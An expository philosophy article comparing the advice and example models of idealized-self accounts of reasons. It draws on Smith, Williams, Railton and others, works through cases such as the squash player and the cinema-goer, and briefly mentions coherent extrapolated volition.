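# The advice model and the example model of idealized-self accounts of reasons

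## What the two models say, and a case that separates them

The advice model and the example model are two accounts of what people have reason to do. In both, a person's reasons depend on an idealized version of that person with full information and no failures of rationality. On the example model, people should do what their idealized selves would do, while on the advice model they should do what their idealized selves would want them to do, given how they actually are. The philosopher Michael Smith named the models in *Internal Reasons* (1995) and argued for the advice model. The same choice arises for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a very powerful AI act on the extrapolated wishes of humankind where those wishes agree.

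The two models often imply the same reasons, because what the idealized self would do is also what it would want the actual person to do. The models differ when the person's failings change what would happen if they tried to copy their idealized self.

### Reasons and motivation

The word "reason" can refer to a motivating reason or a normative reason, and only normative reasons matter here. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, illustrates both with his own typing. He is tapping the keys of his laptop because he wants to write an introduction to his collected essays and believes that tapping the keys will produce one. That desire and belief explain what he is doing, and he calls such a pair a motivating reason. The fact that collections of essays require an introduction justifies the tapping. Philosophers call this a normative reason: a consideration that counts in favour of a person's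 doing something, whether or not it moves them. A hungry cat meowing at the door has a motivating reason but, on Smith's view, no normative reasons, because it isn't sophisticated enough to have them.

Normative reasons can conflict, and they often have some pull on the person who has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes Max and Caroline deciding where to eat. One restaurant serves onion rings the size of doughnuts, but parking there is difficult at that hour. Both facts are reasons, and Max and Caroline feel a slight pull from each.

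Internalists about reasons hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects in the right way with what does or could motivate them. Externalists hold that at least some reasons apply to people whatever they care about. The usual externalist examples are moral. For instance, a dictator who orders a genocide seems to have had a reason not to, even if none of his desires counted against it.

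The best-known argument for internalism comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979). If something is a reason for action, people must sometimes act for that reason, and when they do, it must help to explain what they did. But only something that motivates a person can explain their deliberate action. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, from a Henry James story. Owen's family of soldiers insists that he has a reason to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thinks it very plausible that the family's claim is false if no amount of good reasoning from Owen's own desires, loyalties and projects would lead him to enlist. Externalists remain unpersuaded, and both models come from the internalist side of the dispute.

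### Why present desires are not enough

The simplest internalist theory, that people have a reason to do whatever serves a desire they have now, fails when the desire rests on a mistake. Suppose someone wants to drink from the glass in front of them and does not know that it holds bleach. If they drink, their desire will explain why they drank, but they have no reason to drink. They only think they do, and they would lose the desire if they knew what was in the glass.

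Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. Williams denies that the man has a reason to drink it, even though his desire and belief would explain his doing so. He argues that reasons have to do with a person's rationality as well as with explanation, so a desire that rests on a false belief gives no reason.

People can also have reasons they are unaware of because they don't know the relevant facts. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, imagines wanting a day at the beach when the number 5 bus is the best way to get there. Anyone with that desire has a reason to take the number 5, even if they don't know about it, because they would want to take it if they reasoned well from the facts. Williams limits this to unknown facts that bear fairly closely on what the person is doing. Otherwise, it is more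 natural to say only that they *would* have a reason if they knew.

An internalist who wants to keep reasons tied to motivation, but not to the person's mistakes, therefore has to ask what the person would want without those mistakes. This step is called idealization, and the corrected person is the idealized self. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, lists the three conditions that Smith takes from Williams: the idealized self has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Others require more. Richard Brandt's idealized self has been through "cognitive psychotherapy", and John McDowell's is ideally virtuous.

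Anger is an awkward case for the three conditions, as Smith noticed, because a furious man may have no false beliefs. If idealization is to remove the effects of his fury, it must do so through the condition of correct deliberation. This matters because the case that separates the two models depends on the idealized self being calm.

### The two formulas

Let A be the actual person, A+ the idealized self, C the circumstances that A faces, and φ any action. Then:

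- Example model: A has a reason to φ in C if and only if A+ would be motivated to φ in C.
- Advice model: A has a reason to φ in C if and only if A+ would want A to φ in C.

Some philosophers commit themselves to only one direction of this biconditional. Philip Pettit and Smith, for instance, write "only if" in their version of the advice model, while Tubert writes "if and only if". Either way, the models differ in who φs. On the example model A+ takes A's place and acts, while on the advice model A+ looks on and A acts.

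On both models, C includes the room, the time of day and the other people present. The models can differ over whether it also includes A's weaknesses. The example model puts A+ in A's place, which removes the weaknesses from C because A+ by definition does not have them. On the advice model, C can still include them, because A+ is considering what A should do.

Smith (2004) words the example model differently, so that A+ wants something for himself in *his own* ideal circumstances and A is supposed to do the same. García Duque (2019), in *The concept of 'rationality' in the practical sphere*, describes this version with two worlds, an evaluating world where the idealized self lives and an evaluated world where the actual self lives. A+ forms a desire about the evaluated world on the advice model, but about the evaluating world on the example model, where A has to apply it to his own world.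 Smith's 2004 wording makes the example model look worse than it needs to, since there is little reason to expect conduct suited to one situation to be a good guide in another. The formula above, with A+ facing A's circumstances, is fairer to the model.

An advisor also has to decide which of A's desires to respect. A strong craving for pickles gives a person some reason to eat pickles, even if A+ would have no such craving, so the craving belongs in C. Tubert's test is whether a desire depends on other desires. The desire to drink what is in *this* glass doesn't belong in C, because it depends on wanting a drink and on a belief about what the glass holds, and A+ can discard it if the belief is false. A craving that doesn't depend on anything else can't be corrected this way, so A+ has to take it as given. Tubert also includes in C what A is and isn't capable of doing.

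The two formulas agree in the bleach case because A's only problem is a missing fact. A+ knows what is in the glass, so he would leave it alone, and he would want A to leave it alone too. Leaving the glass on the table is as safe for A as it is for A+, so what A+ would do himself is also what he would want A to do.

### The squash player

Smith's case against the example model adapts one from Gary Watson (1975). A man has just lost a game of squash, and the defeat was so humiliating that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. His idealized self would not have this desire, because it comes entirely from anger and frustration. In the same situation, that self would walk across the court and shake the winner's hand. But if the actual player went anywhere near his opponent, he would hit him.

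On the example model, the player has a reason to cross the court, because A+ would cross it. On the advice model, A+ takes account of the player's temper and wants him to stay away. Smith thinks the second answer is plainly right. In the passage that García Duque quotes, he says the player has reason to "smile politely and leave the scene as soon as possible".

Some invented numbers show where the disagreement comes from. Say that a handshake is worth 10, leaving politely is worth 6, and an assault is worth −100. Say also that the actual player, if he crosses, has a 0.9 chance of hitting his opponent, while his idealized self has no chance of doing so. For A+, then, crossing is worth 10. For A it is worth

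0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = 1 − 90 = −89.

Leaving is worth 6 to either of them. Crossing is worth 10 to A+, so on the example model A should cross. But crossing is worth −89 to A, so on the advice model A should leave. Both calculations use the same values for a handshake and an assault. The models give different answers because crossing the court has different results depending on who does it, even if A and A+ agree completely about how good or bad those results are.

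Multiplying values by chances is a familiar method. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, uses it to calculate what he calls expected desirability, which he distinguishes from the question of which option would in fact bring about something desirable. The distinction matters a little here because an idealized self with full information might know whether the player will lash out, and the 0.9 would then become 1 or 0. The example assumes that even complete knowledge of the man's temper leaves the outcome partly to chance.

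If the chance of assault is p, crossing is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p to the actual player. This is more than 6 only when p is below 4/110, or about 3.6%, and in that range the two models give the same verdict.

| Chance of assault if A crosses | Worth of crossing for A | Example model | Advice model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | cross | cross |
| 1% | 8.9 | cross | cross |
| 5% | 4.5 | cross | leave |
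| 90% | −89 | cross | leave |

The threshold is low because a successful handshake is only 4 points better than leaving, while an assault is 106 points worse. If the disaster were milder, the player could be much less reliable and the handshake would still be worth attempting. On these numbers, a one-in-twenty risk of violence is already enough for the case to work, so the player need not be almost certain to turn violent.

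García Duque doubts that the case shows much. He points out that losing players feel like this and shake hands anyway, and that we teach sportsmanship so that they will. If the player can stop to think, his idealized self can advise the handshake, and the distinction between the models starts to look artificial. García Duque is right about many real players, since someone with a 1% chance of lashing out should cross the court on either model. But the models still differ. In the table, the example model's answer is "cross" in every row because it doesn't depend on A's chance of assault, whereas the advice changes once that risk is high enough.

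García Duque also wonders whether the idealized self is just settling for advice that A is more likely to accept. Smith's case doesn't depend on that, because the player might willingly accept the advice to shake hands, cross the court intending to follow it, and still swing the racket when he gets there.

Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's paper, argues that because my better self stays calm where I am tense, it would be foolish to copy him and wiser to ask him what I should do, given my hang-ups. This is persuasive, but Robert Johnson, who defends the example model, argues that the example model can accommodate the squash player. Smith's own case for the advice model rests on a wider argument about what gives reasons their authority.

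The arithmetic shows only that, on the advice model, the player has much more reason to leave than to go over and shake hands. Pettit and Smith make the stronger claim that he has "no reason at all" to go over and shake hands. Williams says explicitly that people can have a reason to do something while having stronger reasons against it, and sportsmanship might give the player a reason of that kind. Someone who thinks so can still agree with Smith about what the player should do.

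### Reasons and a person's good

The squash case is about what a man has reason to do, whereas other theories use an idealized self to say what is *good for* a person. One reason the player has not to swing his racket is that it would injure his opponent's face, and this reason doesn't depend on the player's own good. The two kinds of theory are still closely related. According to Teresa Robertson, David Sobel explains idealized-self accounts of reasons by analogy with accounts of well-being such as Henry Sidgwick's. Sidgwick identifies a man's future good on the whole with what he would now desire and seek if he had full information. Philosophers call a view of either kind an "ideal advisor theory" if it holds that what counts is what the idealized self would want *for the actual self*.

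The distinction between the example and advice models also applies to accounts of a person's good. Suppose a man has never enjoyed a novel, but his idealized self, who knows exactly what *War and Peace* has to offer, would happily spend the summer reading it. On the example model, spending the summer this way is good for the man because his idealized self would choose it. On the advice model, his good depends on what his idealized self would want for him as he actually is. Since the book would soon bore him, his idealized self may well want him to spend the summer on something else.

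## The example model and the case for it

Internalists want reasons to connect with motivation, and the example model makes the connection simple because whenever a person has a reason to do something, an idealized version of that person wants to do it. On the advice model, A's idealized self, A+, only wants A to act, so neither A nor A+ may have any motive to perform the action himself. This is the main reason for an internalist to prefer the example model. The case for it starts from Williams, who wrote before Smith named the two models.

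### Reasons that can explain what people do

Williams thinks that a reason must be able to explain the action of the person who has it. This isn't enough, since we can explain why a man who mistakes petrol for gin drinks it, even though he has no reason to. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams therefore adds that whatever we can truly say about a man's reasons must be something he could discover by deliberating. When the man learns that the bottle contains petrol, he still wants gin, but he can see that he won't get any from this bottle.

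Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to it from the motives the person already has. Those motives include loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response as well as cravings, and they needn't be selfish. Williams also takes a broad view of what deliberation can do. Someone with two conflicting desires may find that they can satisfy one today and the other tomorrow, and someone who wants an entertaining evening may work out what would make it entertaining. Deliberation also includes imagination, since picturing an outcome in detail may lead a person to stop wanting it or to start.

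The test still has limits. Williams considers a patient who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. If this indifference doesn't rest on a false belief, and no deliberation from his other motives would change it, then the patient has no internal reason to take the medicine. Williams accepts this, but adds that we would rarely know that someone met all these conditions. When we tell such a patient he has a reason to take his medicine, we may well suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

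The test leads easily to the example model. If the man with the bottle deliberates soundly, then by the end he knows about the petrol and would leave the bottle alone. If A+ is just A after deliberating soundly, then the example model follows: A has a reason to do what A+ would be motivated to do.

Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, reads Williams as holding the example model. Tubert agrees that Williams mostly seems to have this model in mind, but she thinks the advice model captures his view better. Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, denies that Williams needs an ideal self. On his reading, Williams requires a route from the person's present motives, but not an imagined perfected person at the end of it.

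### Whether the explanatory requirement proves anything

Sobel argues that the requirement that reasons be able to explain action can't support internalism in the way Williams hopes. He imagines a woman with no interest in counting blades of grass, who would acquire one only through radical brain surgery. After the surgery, considerations in favour of counting grass could explain what she does. If a reason only has to explain her action in some possible situation, these considerations meet the requirement, and so would almost anything else. Williams wants to exclude the surgery. But if he does so by allowing only situations in which she has deliberated soundly from her present motives, the requirement restates internalism and can't be an argument for it.

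Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, finds a similar difficulty in the word "possible". Williams's argument is valid only if the word has the same sense in both premises, and that sense has to be weak enough for one premise to be plausible and strong enough for the other.

These are good objections to Williams's argument against externalists, but they count less against the example model, because its defenders are arguing with other internalists. Someone can accept that reasons must be able to explain action without thinking this proves internalism, and Tubert leaves room for this position. The example model has an advantage for such a person, because if A has a reason to φ, then A+ would be motivated to φ, so the reason could explain the action of at least one version of A. This holds only if A+ can be in A's circumstances.

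Sobel also questions how Williams decides what sound deliberation includes. Williams lets us correct a person's facts and reasoning, but not add a concern for morality or for the person's own future. His reason is that every rational deliberator already has a general interest in being correctly informed. Sobel replies that Williams gives no argument for this claim, although he demands one from anyone who wants to build morality into rationality. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't justify the distinction. If all rational people wanted to look at great paintings, it wouldn't follow that sound deliberation is deliberation in front of great paintings.

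Sobel agrees with Williams that sound deliberation involves knowing the facts and doesn't have to involve morality or prudence, but he wants a better argument for this view. The dispute matters to the example model because it concerns what A+ is like, and philosophers can disagree about that even if they agree that A should do what A+ would do.

### The rational person and the wise person

Christine Korsgaard's version of internalism leaves that question open. Korsgaard (2012) writes as a Kantian in *Skepticism about practical reason*, first published in 1986. Kantians in this sense hope to explain ethical judgments by rational standards that apply directly to conduct or deliberation. Korsgaard holds that claims about reasons "must be capable of motivating rational persons". If grief, rage or illness stops people from responding to a consideration, the consideration may still be a reason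 for them, because they may not have been fully rational at the time.

This fits the example model closely. To find out whether a consideration is a reason for A, we ask whether it would move A if A were rational, that is, whether it would move A+. The model also plausibly explains what goes wrong when reasons fail to move people. For example, the thought of good sportsmanship doesn't move the squash player because he is furious.

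Korsgaard and Williams differ over where A+'s motives come from. Williams thinks they must derive from the motives A already has. He doubts, for instance, that we can generally show a purely selfish person to be irrational. Korsgaard's requirement allows for principles that would move every rational person, whatever else that person wanted. If there are such principles, and one of them is to help others, even the selfish person has a reason to help, because his rational self would want to. The example model is neutral on this, so either philosopher could accept it.

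In an older version, a wise person sets the standard. Aristotle calls this person the *phronimos*, someone with practical wisdom, and defines what virtue requires by that person's judgment. McDowell uses the same figure in his dispute with Williams. A person with the right upbringing sees what matters in a situation and responds to it, and what others have reason to do depends on how that person would respond. Much of moral education seems to work this way. Children learn generosity partly by copying generous people, long before they can explain why those people act as they do.

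Williams's first objection, as Sušnik reports it, was that a claim about what some ideal type would want may fail to be distinctively about A, as a claim about A's reasons ought to be. His second, in a passage that Tubert quotes, was that a sensible adult will take into account the "ways in which he relevantly fails to be a phronimos". For example, a man who knows that he drinks too much has a good reason not to keep a bottle of whisky in his desk, even though a temperate man can keep one there. This second objection is very close to Smith's point about the squash player, which makes it harder to read Williams as a straightforward defender of the example model.

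One further attraction of the example model is that the idealized self would follow his own recommendation. García Duque observes that on the advice model, A+ would do one thing and recommend something quite different. This is probably not a problem for an advisor. Expert climbers who climb without a rope aren't being inconsistent when they tell a beginner to use one.

### Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt

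Theories of a person's good face the same choice between models, and philosophers disagree about who held which. Connie Rosati, in a 1995 article on full-information accounts of the good, classes the theories of Sidgwick, John Rawls, Brandt and Peter Railton as ideal advisor theories. Sobel, who takes the term from her, thinks that Sidgwick and Brandt held a simpler view, on which a person's good is whatever the improved person would himself pursue.

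Their wording differs in ways that matter for this:

| Philosopher | Better conditions | What then settles the person's good |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | He accurately foresees and fully imagines the results of every course open to him | What he would now desire and seek |
| Rawls | He knows the relevant facts and deliberates carefully | The plan of life he would choose |
| Brandt | He has confronted his desires with the facts, repeatedly and vividly | The desires he would then have |
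| Railton | He has full and vivid information and makes no errors of reasoning | What he would want his actual self to want or pursue |

Only Railton's formula, "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", mentions the person twice, once as the one who wants and once as the one he wants something for. In Sidgwick's formula, the same man has the foresight and does the seeking. Brandt asks which desires would survive the process, and these are ordinary desires for things, which don't require a second self.

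An example from James Griffin, which Sobel uses against Sidgwick, shows that the difference is more than grammatical. A fully informed person would have a refined palate and might pay a great deal for a complex wine that tastes just like a cheap one to the ordinary person. If the ordinary person's good is what the informed person would seek, the expensive wine is much better for him, which is hard to believe. An advisor would tell him to save his money. Sobel's objection works only if Sidgwick isn't describing an advisor, and Sidgwick's words "desire and seek" suggest that he isn't.

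Rawls is harder to place. His improved person makes a choice of his own, which sounds like the example model, but he chooses a plan for a whole life that an ordinary person will have to carry out, which is a bit like giving advice. One could say something similar of Sidgwick, whose formula concerns a man's *future* good. If the man loses his perfect foresight tomorrow, today he is choosing on behalf of someone less well informed.

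This may be why Rosati treats them all as advisor theories. She is also criticizing these theories, and according to Sobel she agrees that the advisor version is better, so attributing it to all of them is charitable. But Sobel's classification is a more accurate reading of the texts. Sidgwick and Brandt wrote example-model theories, Rawls probably did too, and Railton's is an advisor theory.

### Putting the player's temper into the circumstances

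In *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, Johnson (1997) defends the example model against Smith. He argues that it can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that the advice model collapses into the example model if it connects reasons to motivation at all. In his view, Smith has mistaken his own unambitious conception of practical rationality for a new account of how reasons relate to motivation.

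The obvious way to accommodate the squash player is to count his proneness to lose control among the circumstances C, so that A+ has to act with the same temper as A. If A+ is as likely as A to hit his opponent, crossing the court is worth exactly as much to him as it is to A. A+ would therefore leave whenever the risk makes leaving better for A, and on the example model A should then leave as well. The two models now agree about Smith's case whatever the risk is.

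This matches how we often talk. When a man with a bad temper feels his anger rising and walks away, we think he has behaved sensibly, and we don't insist that a truly rational man would have had no temper to manage. This helps explain Johnson's remark about an unambitious conception of rationality. If being rational means coping well with one's failings, we can reach Smith's verdict about the player without appealing to an advisor.

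But A+ by definition has no failures of rationality, and hitting someone in a rage against one's own better judgment looks like one. A+ isn't fully rational if he has a 90% chance of doing it, and he isn't in A's circumstances if he has no chance of doing it. Sušnik argues more generally that when part of my situation is that I am not ideal, my ideal self can't enter it without changing it or ceasing to be ideal. Tubert similarly objects that we can't ask what a sound deliberator would do when not deliberating soundly. Supposing that A+ only *believes* he will lose control doesn't help, because that belief would be false and A+ has no false beliefs.

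A better reply is that people can be fully rational now and irrational later. Suppose a woman has taken a strong sleeping pill and then remembers that she was going to drive home. She is thinking perfectly clearly but knows that she soon won't be, so she gives her keys to a friend. Smith and Jeanette Kennett call acting now to prevent a later lapse diachronic self-control. Smith regards it as unproblematic. Synchronic self-control, where a person has to master a desire while in its grip, is much harder to explain.

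If the squash player is calm when the match ends and will lose his temper only when he gets close to the winner, then a fully rational person can be in his position. That person would leave, so Johnson's defence succeeds. The idealization applies only to the moment of decision and doesn't change the rest of the player's life.

In Smith's version, however, the player is already furious, which raises the question of whether A+ is furious too. If he isn't, we need to explain why he would become furious again on his way across the court. If he is, idealization has corrected only his beliefs and reasoning, not his passions. The second option is at least coherent, since a man can know all the facts and reason correctly that he ought to leave while shaking with anger.

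But a furious A+ also wants to hit his opponent. On the example model, A has a reason to do what A+ would be motivated to do, so A has some reason to smash his opponent in the face. Defenders could reply that only A+'s strongest motive counts. That would give the right verdict about what the player should do overall, but it would rule out all the weaker reasons that Williams thinks people also have, including any reason to shake hands. An advisor doesn't face this problem, because he can know about the player's rage and allow for it without feeling any himself.

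Sušnik would rather drop the ideal self and go back to Williams's test. He thinks the squash case shows only that the player can't presently act on his reason to congratulate the winner. The player still has that reason, and his anger is an obstacle that ought to be removed. This is plausible, especially if we add that, by the same test, the player can have a stronger reason to leave. He presumably doesn't want to injure anyone, and if he recognizes how angry he is, he can reason from that motive to walking off the court. This reasoning starts from his actual motives and treats his anger as a fact about his situation.

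The version of the example model that survives has a much more modest ideal. In this version, A+ is A with better information and reasoning about the matter at hand, and with most of his character intact. Even this A+ will sometimes have different reasons from A. Williams said, in a remark that Sušnik quotes, that such problems can always arise until there is no difference between the actual person and the improved one. At that point A+ would make every mistake that A makes, including drinking the petrol.

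## The advice model and the case for it

The example model struggles with the squash player because it puts A+ in A's place. A+ is calm and A is furious, so the substitution changes the situation. On the advice model, A+ stays outside A's situation and only has desires about it, so he can allow for A's temper without sharing it. Smith argues in *Internal Reasons* that we need this model to explain why reasons have authority over us. Nine years earlier, Railton had given an account of a person's good with much the same structure.

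### Two worlds

Smith starts from what he regards as a platitude, that people have a normative reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, credits Smith's 1995 paper with identifying an ambiguity in this platitude. The people who have the desires are fully rational, but the platitude leaves open whether the people who act are fully rational too.

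Smith removes the ambiguity by distinguishing the evaluating world from the evaluated world. On the advice model, A's idealized self, A+, forms a desire in the evaluating world about what A does in the evaluated world, where A's temper, knowledge and opportunities are as they actually are.

A desire in one world can be about conduct in another, just as ordinary desires can be about situations other than the one a person is in. People have desires about what will happen after they die, and about situations in which they themselves would be different. A woman who speaks fluent Japanese has no use for a phrasebook in Tokyo. But even as a fluent speaker, she would want herself to carry one in a situation where she had never learned the language.

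In the advice model, A+ has to keep his knowledge and calm while he forms the desire, and he lacks them only in the situation the desire is about. This is easy to misstate. Overton, for example, explains the model by saying that I should ask my better self what he would do if he were me. Taken literally, this is the wrong question, because if he were exactly like me he would do whatever I am going to do, and the squash player's better self would swing the racket. Similarly, it would be wrong to ask what the woman would want if she spoke no Japanese, since she might then be overconfident and leave the phrasebook at home.

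### Smith's argument

Smith begins with what he takes to be a conceptual truth, that an act is desirable for a person if she would desire to do it were she fully rational. He treats "it is desirable for her to do this" as interchangeable with "she has a reason to do this". We get the advice model if we then take the rational self's desire to be about what the actual person does.

Smith accepts the three conditions on full rationality that he finds in Williams, but he thinks Williams leaves something out of correct deliberation. According to Hills, Smith holds that we also deliberate by trying to fit our particular desires into a more coherent and unified set. We have some grounds for acquiring a more general desire if it would make sense of several specific ones, and we may drop a desire that fits with nothing else we care about. Smith thinks this process could transform what a person wants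 if it went on long enough.

Smith then claims that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what is to be done in any given circumstances. He says that a rational person who deliberates is partly looking for a set of desires that other rational people would also reach. Williams, by contrast, thinks that people who start with different motives can end up with different reasons. In a later paper that Strandberg quotes, Smith argues that the desires a person merely happens to have are arbitrary, and that nothing arbitrary could justify an action.

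If two people are given free opera tickets, and one loves opera while the other can't stand it, surely only the first has much reason to go. It may therefore seem absurd that everyone should have the same reasons. The advice model helps Smith answer this objection because A's tastes can be part of his circumstances. Every fully rational person could want the opera lover to go and the other to stay at home, so they would agree about what each should do. This is harder to say on the example model, where A+ acts on his own desires, which Smith thinks every other rational person would share.

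The last part of the argument explains how beliefs about reasons have authority over desires. Smith asks us to imagine two people who both believe that they would desire to do something if their desires were fully informed, coherent and unified. Only one of them desires to do it. Smith thinks that this person's attitudes clearly fit together better, even if the belief is false. So a person who believes she has a reason to act, but has no desire to, is irrational by her own standards.

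This argument works much better on the advice model. Suppose the squash player believes that his better self would want to shake hands in his own, calmer circumstances. He can coherently believe this and have no wish to cross the court, because the belief is only about how someone calmer would behave. But if he believes that his better self would want *him* to leave, then the desire he lacks and the desire he thinks he ought to have are both for him to leave. Whether the belief would get him to leave is a further question.

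The most doubtful claim here is that rational people would agree. Hills imagines liking greyhounds because they are strong, poodles because they are elegant, and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. A person with these preferences may well come to love dogs in general, but rationality doesn't require it, and someone who doesn't generalize may find they dislike Scottish terriers. Hills compares this with beliefs about swans. Europeans had seen only white ones, but it would be strange to say that reason required them to conclude that all swans are white.

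Hills also denies that conflicting desires are defective the way contradictory beliefs are. A man with five dollars may want to give all of it to the Red Cross and all of it to the March of Dimes. He can't do both, but he wouldn't be a better or more rational person if he stopped caring about one of them.

Overton asks why a person's more arbitrary desires shouldn't survive deliberation unchanged. He thinks Smith's argument has more force against the idea that *moral* reasons vary from person to person than against the idea that reasons in general do. Smith accepts that rational people might not converge, and concludes that there would then be no reasons for action at all. This is very hard to accept, because we can be much more confident that the squash player has a reason not to hit anyone than that all possible rational creatures would want the same things.

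The advice model doesn't depend on convergence. We could say that A's reasons depend on what A+ would want A to do, and let A+'s desires be whatever A's own desires would become with better information and reasoning. The player would still have a reason to leave, provided that he doesn't really want to injure people. We would lose Smith's explanation of why reasons aren't arbitrary, but that may not matter to someone who was never convinced that reasons needed to be the same for everyone.

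### Railton's formula

Railton's theory has this more modest form. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he tries to show that facts about what is good for people are natural facts, which we can investigate like any others. He begins with what people actually want, and compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet. Both reactions depend on the person, the thing and the surrounding conditions. But people's wants often come from ignorance or confusion, so they are a poor guide to what is good for them.

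He therefore imagines A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of himself and his environment. This idealized A, called A+, also makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, "or, more generally, to seek", if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. The shortest version of the account is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

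Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. His idealized self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated as well as homesick. Travellers often don't notice dehydration because it doesn't always feel like thirst. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset Lonnie's stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Drinking plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness.

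Lonnie-Plus also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids, and what will happen to him if he goes without them. Knowing this, Lonnie-Plus would want himself, if he were in Lonnie's place, to want clear fluids rather than milk. So on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie, although he doesn't want them.

Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's desires were closer to his interests. Tad may have known the standard treatment for dehydration, or he may just have been lucky. We can't explain the difference by saying that only Tad satisfied his desires, since both men did what they wanted.

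This story supports the idea that a person's good can differ from what he wants, but it gives little reason to prefer the advice model to the example model. If Lonnie-Plus were in Lonnie's dehydrated body and kept his own knowledge, he would drink clear fluids himself. As in the bleach case, Lonnie's only problem is that he lacks a fact, and the same drink is right for both of them. The models would differ if, for example, Lonnie disliked water so much that he would give up after one sip, while Lonnie-Plus had the willpower to finish the bottle. Lonnie-Plus might then advise Lonnie to drink weak tea, even though he would drink the water himself.

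Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. Lonnie-Plus knows these facts, and that is why he wants Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton compares this to an ideally informed physicist's judgment about radioactive decay. She might put the chance of some event at one fifth, but her judgment doesn't make the chance one fifth. Railton also thinks that if we had a good enough theory of how people's desires change with their beliefs, we could work out a person's interests without mentioning A+.

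By contrast, Smith describes Williams as holding that a consideration justifies an action because the action accords with the person's idealized desires. On such a view, anything odd about A+ is a problem for the theory itself. On Railton's view, A+ is more like a measuring instrument. Railton admits that it may be unreliable, because it might be psychologically impossible for A+ to set aside his own present desires when he considers what to want for A. Railton therefore calls for caution about what we infer from A+'s wants.

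Railton also says that individuals differ and needn't have the same basic interests, though similar people in similar situations can be expected to have similar ones. He allows that some people might have interests in things the rest of us find repulsive. He thinks we can still object that those things are morally bad without denying that they are good for the person who has those interests.

### Looking up the film times

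*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson 2013) gives a better case for choosing between the models. Suppose A wants to go to the cinema but doesn't know when the film starts. Looking up the times is obviously worthwhile. But A+, the fully informed version of A, already knows them and so has no desire to look them up. On the example model, then, A has no reason to check. On the advice model, A can have a reason, because A+ can want A to check even though he has no need to do so himself.

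Railton makes the same point about information in general. Becoming fully informed may change a person's interests, so Railton asks what A+ would want for A rather than for himself. A+ presumably doesn't want any more knowledge, since he knows there is none left to acquire, but he might still want himself to want more if he were in A's place.

The cinema case strongly supports the advice model because it doesn't involve any kind of weakness. The cinema-goer is sensible and just doesn't know what is on, whereas the squash player has a bad temper, which defenders of the example model can try to count among his circumstances. Almost everyone is in the cinema-goer's position most of the time, and finding things out is among the most common things people have reason to do.

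Suppose, however, that the film starts at 7.40 and it takes twenty minutes to get there. A+ knows this, so he might simply want A to leave at 7.20 rather than look up the times. That would get A to the film and save him the trouble of checking. A is able to leave at 7.20, at least in the sense that nothing would stop him.

The best answer is that A+ has to treat A's ignorance of the times as a limit on what A can do. In one sense, anyone who can turn a dial can open a combination safe, but we wouldn't advise a person who doesn't know the combination to "just dial the right numbers". Similarly, the cinema-goer could leave at the right time by luck, but he can do so reliably only by checking the times first. If A+ ignores this limit, he will often recommend lucky guesses, and the advice model will explain no better than the example model why people should look things up.

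### Three meanings of "advice"

The film case also shows that "advice" can be a misleading word, because what A+ would want A to do is different from what A+ would say to A if they could talk. A+ would want the cinema-goer to look up the times. But if A+ could talk to him, he would tell him that the film starts at 7.40, and the cinema-goer would no longer have a reason to check.

Correct advice can even lead someone to do the wrong thing. Suppose a man owes his sister an apology after a quarrel and is about to phone her, but he resents instructions so much that he will refuse if anyone tells him to apologize. His idealized self, A+, wants him to call, but telling him so would stop him, while telling him not to bother would make him call out of contrariness.

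This man has reason to apologize, and this is what A+ wants him to do. But an A+ who chose his words for their effect would say "don't bother". If the man's reasons depended on what A+ would choose to say, he would have a reason not to apologize, which is the wrong answer. We could avoid this by supposing that A+ always speaks sincerely and that hearing the advice only informs A of it. But then we might as well talk about what A+ wants, since the speech adds nothing.

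Advice can also concern what A should *want*. Murphy (1999) compares several theories that define a person's good by hypothetical desires, and observes that only Railton's appeals to desires about desires. The other writers mostly speak of what A+ wants A to do, or use a word like "advise" or "recommend":

| Source | What A+ does | Meaning of "advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Strandberg, on Smith | desires that A act | what A+ wants A to do |
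| Railton | wants A to want something, or to seek it | what A+ would want A to want |
| Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, on Sobel | recommends an act to A | what A+ would say, if taken literally |
| Muehlhauser and Williamson | advises A to pursue something | what A+ would say, if taken literally |

Sobel probably doesn't mean to make a person's reasons depend on an imaginary conversation. Muehlhauser and Williamson probably don't either, since they include Railton's theory among those they describe, although Railton's definition doesn't require A+ to speak to A. Discussions of Smith can be similarly loose. One summary of his view has the fully rational self "advise" the actual person, although Smith's own platitude mentions only desire.

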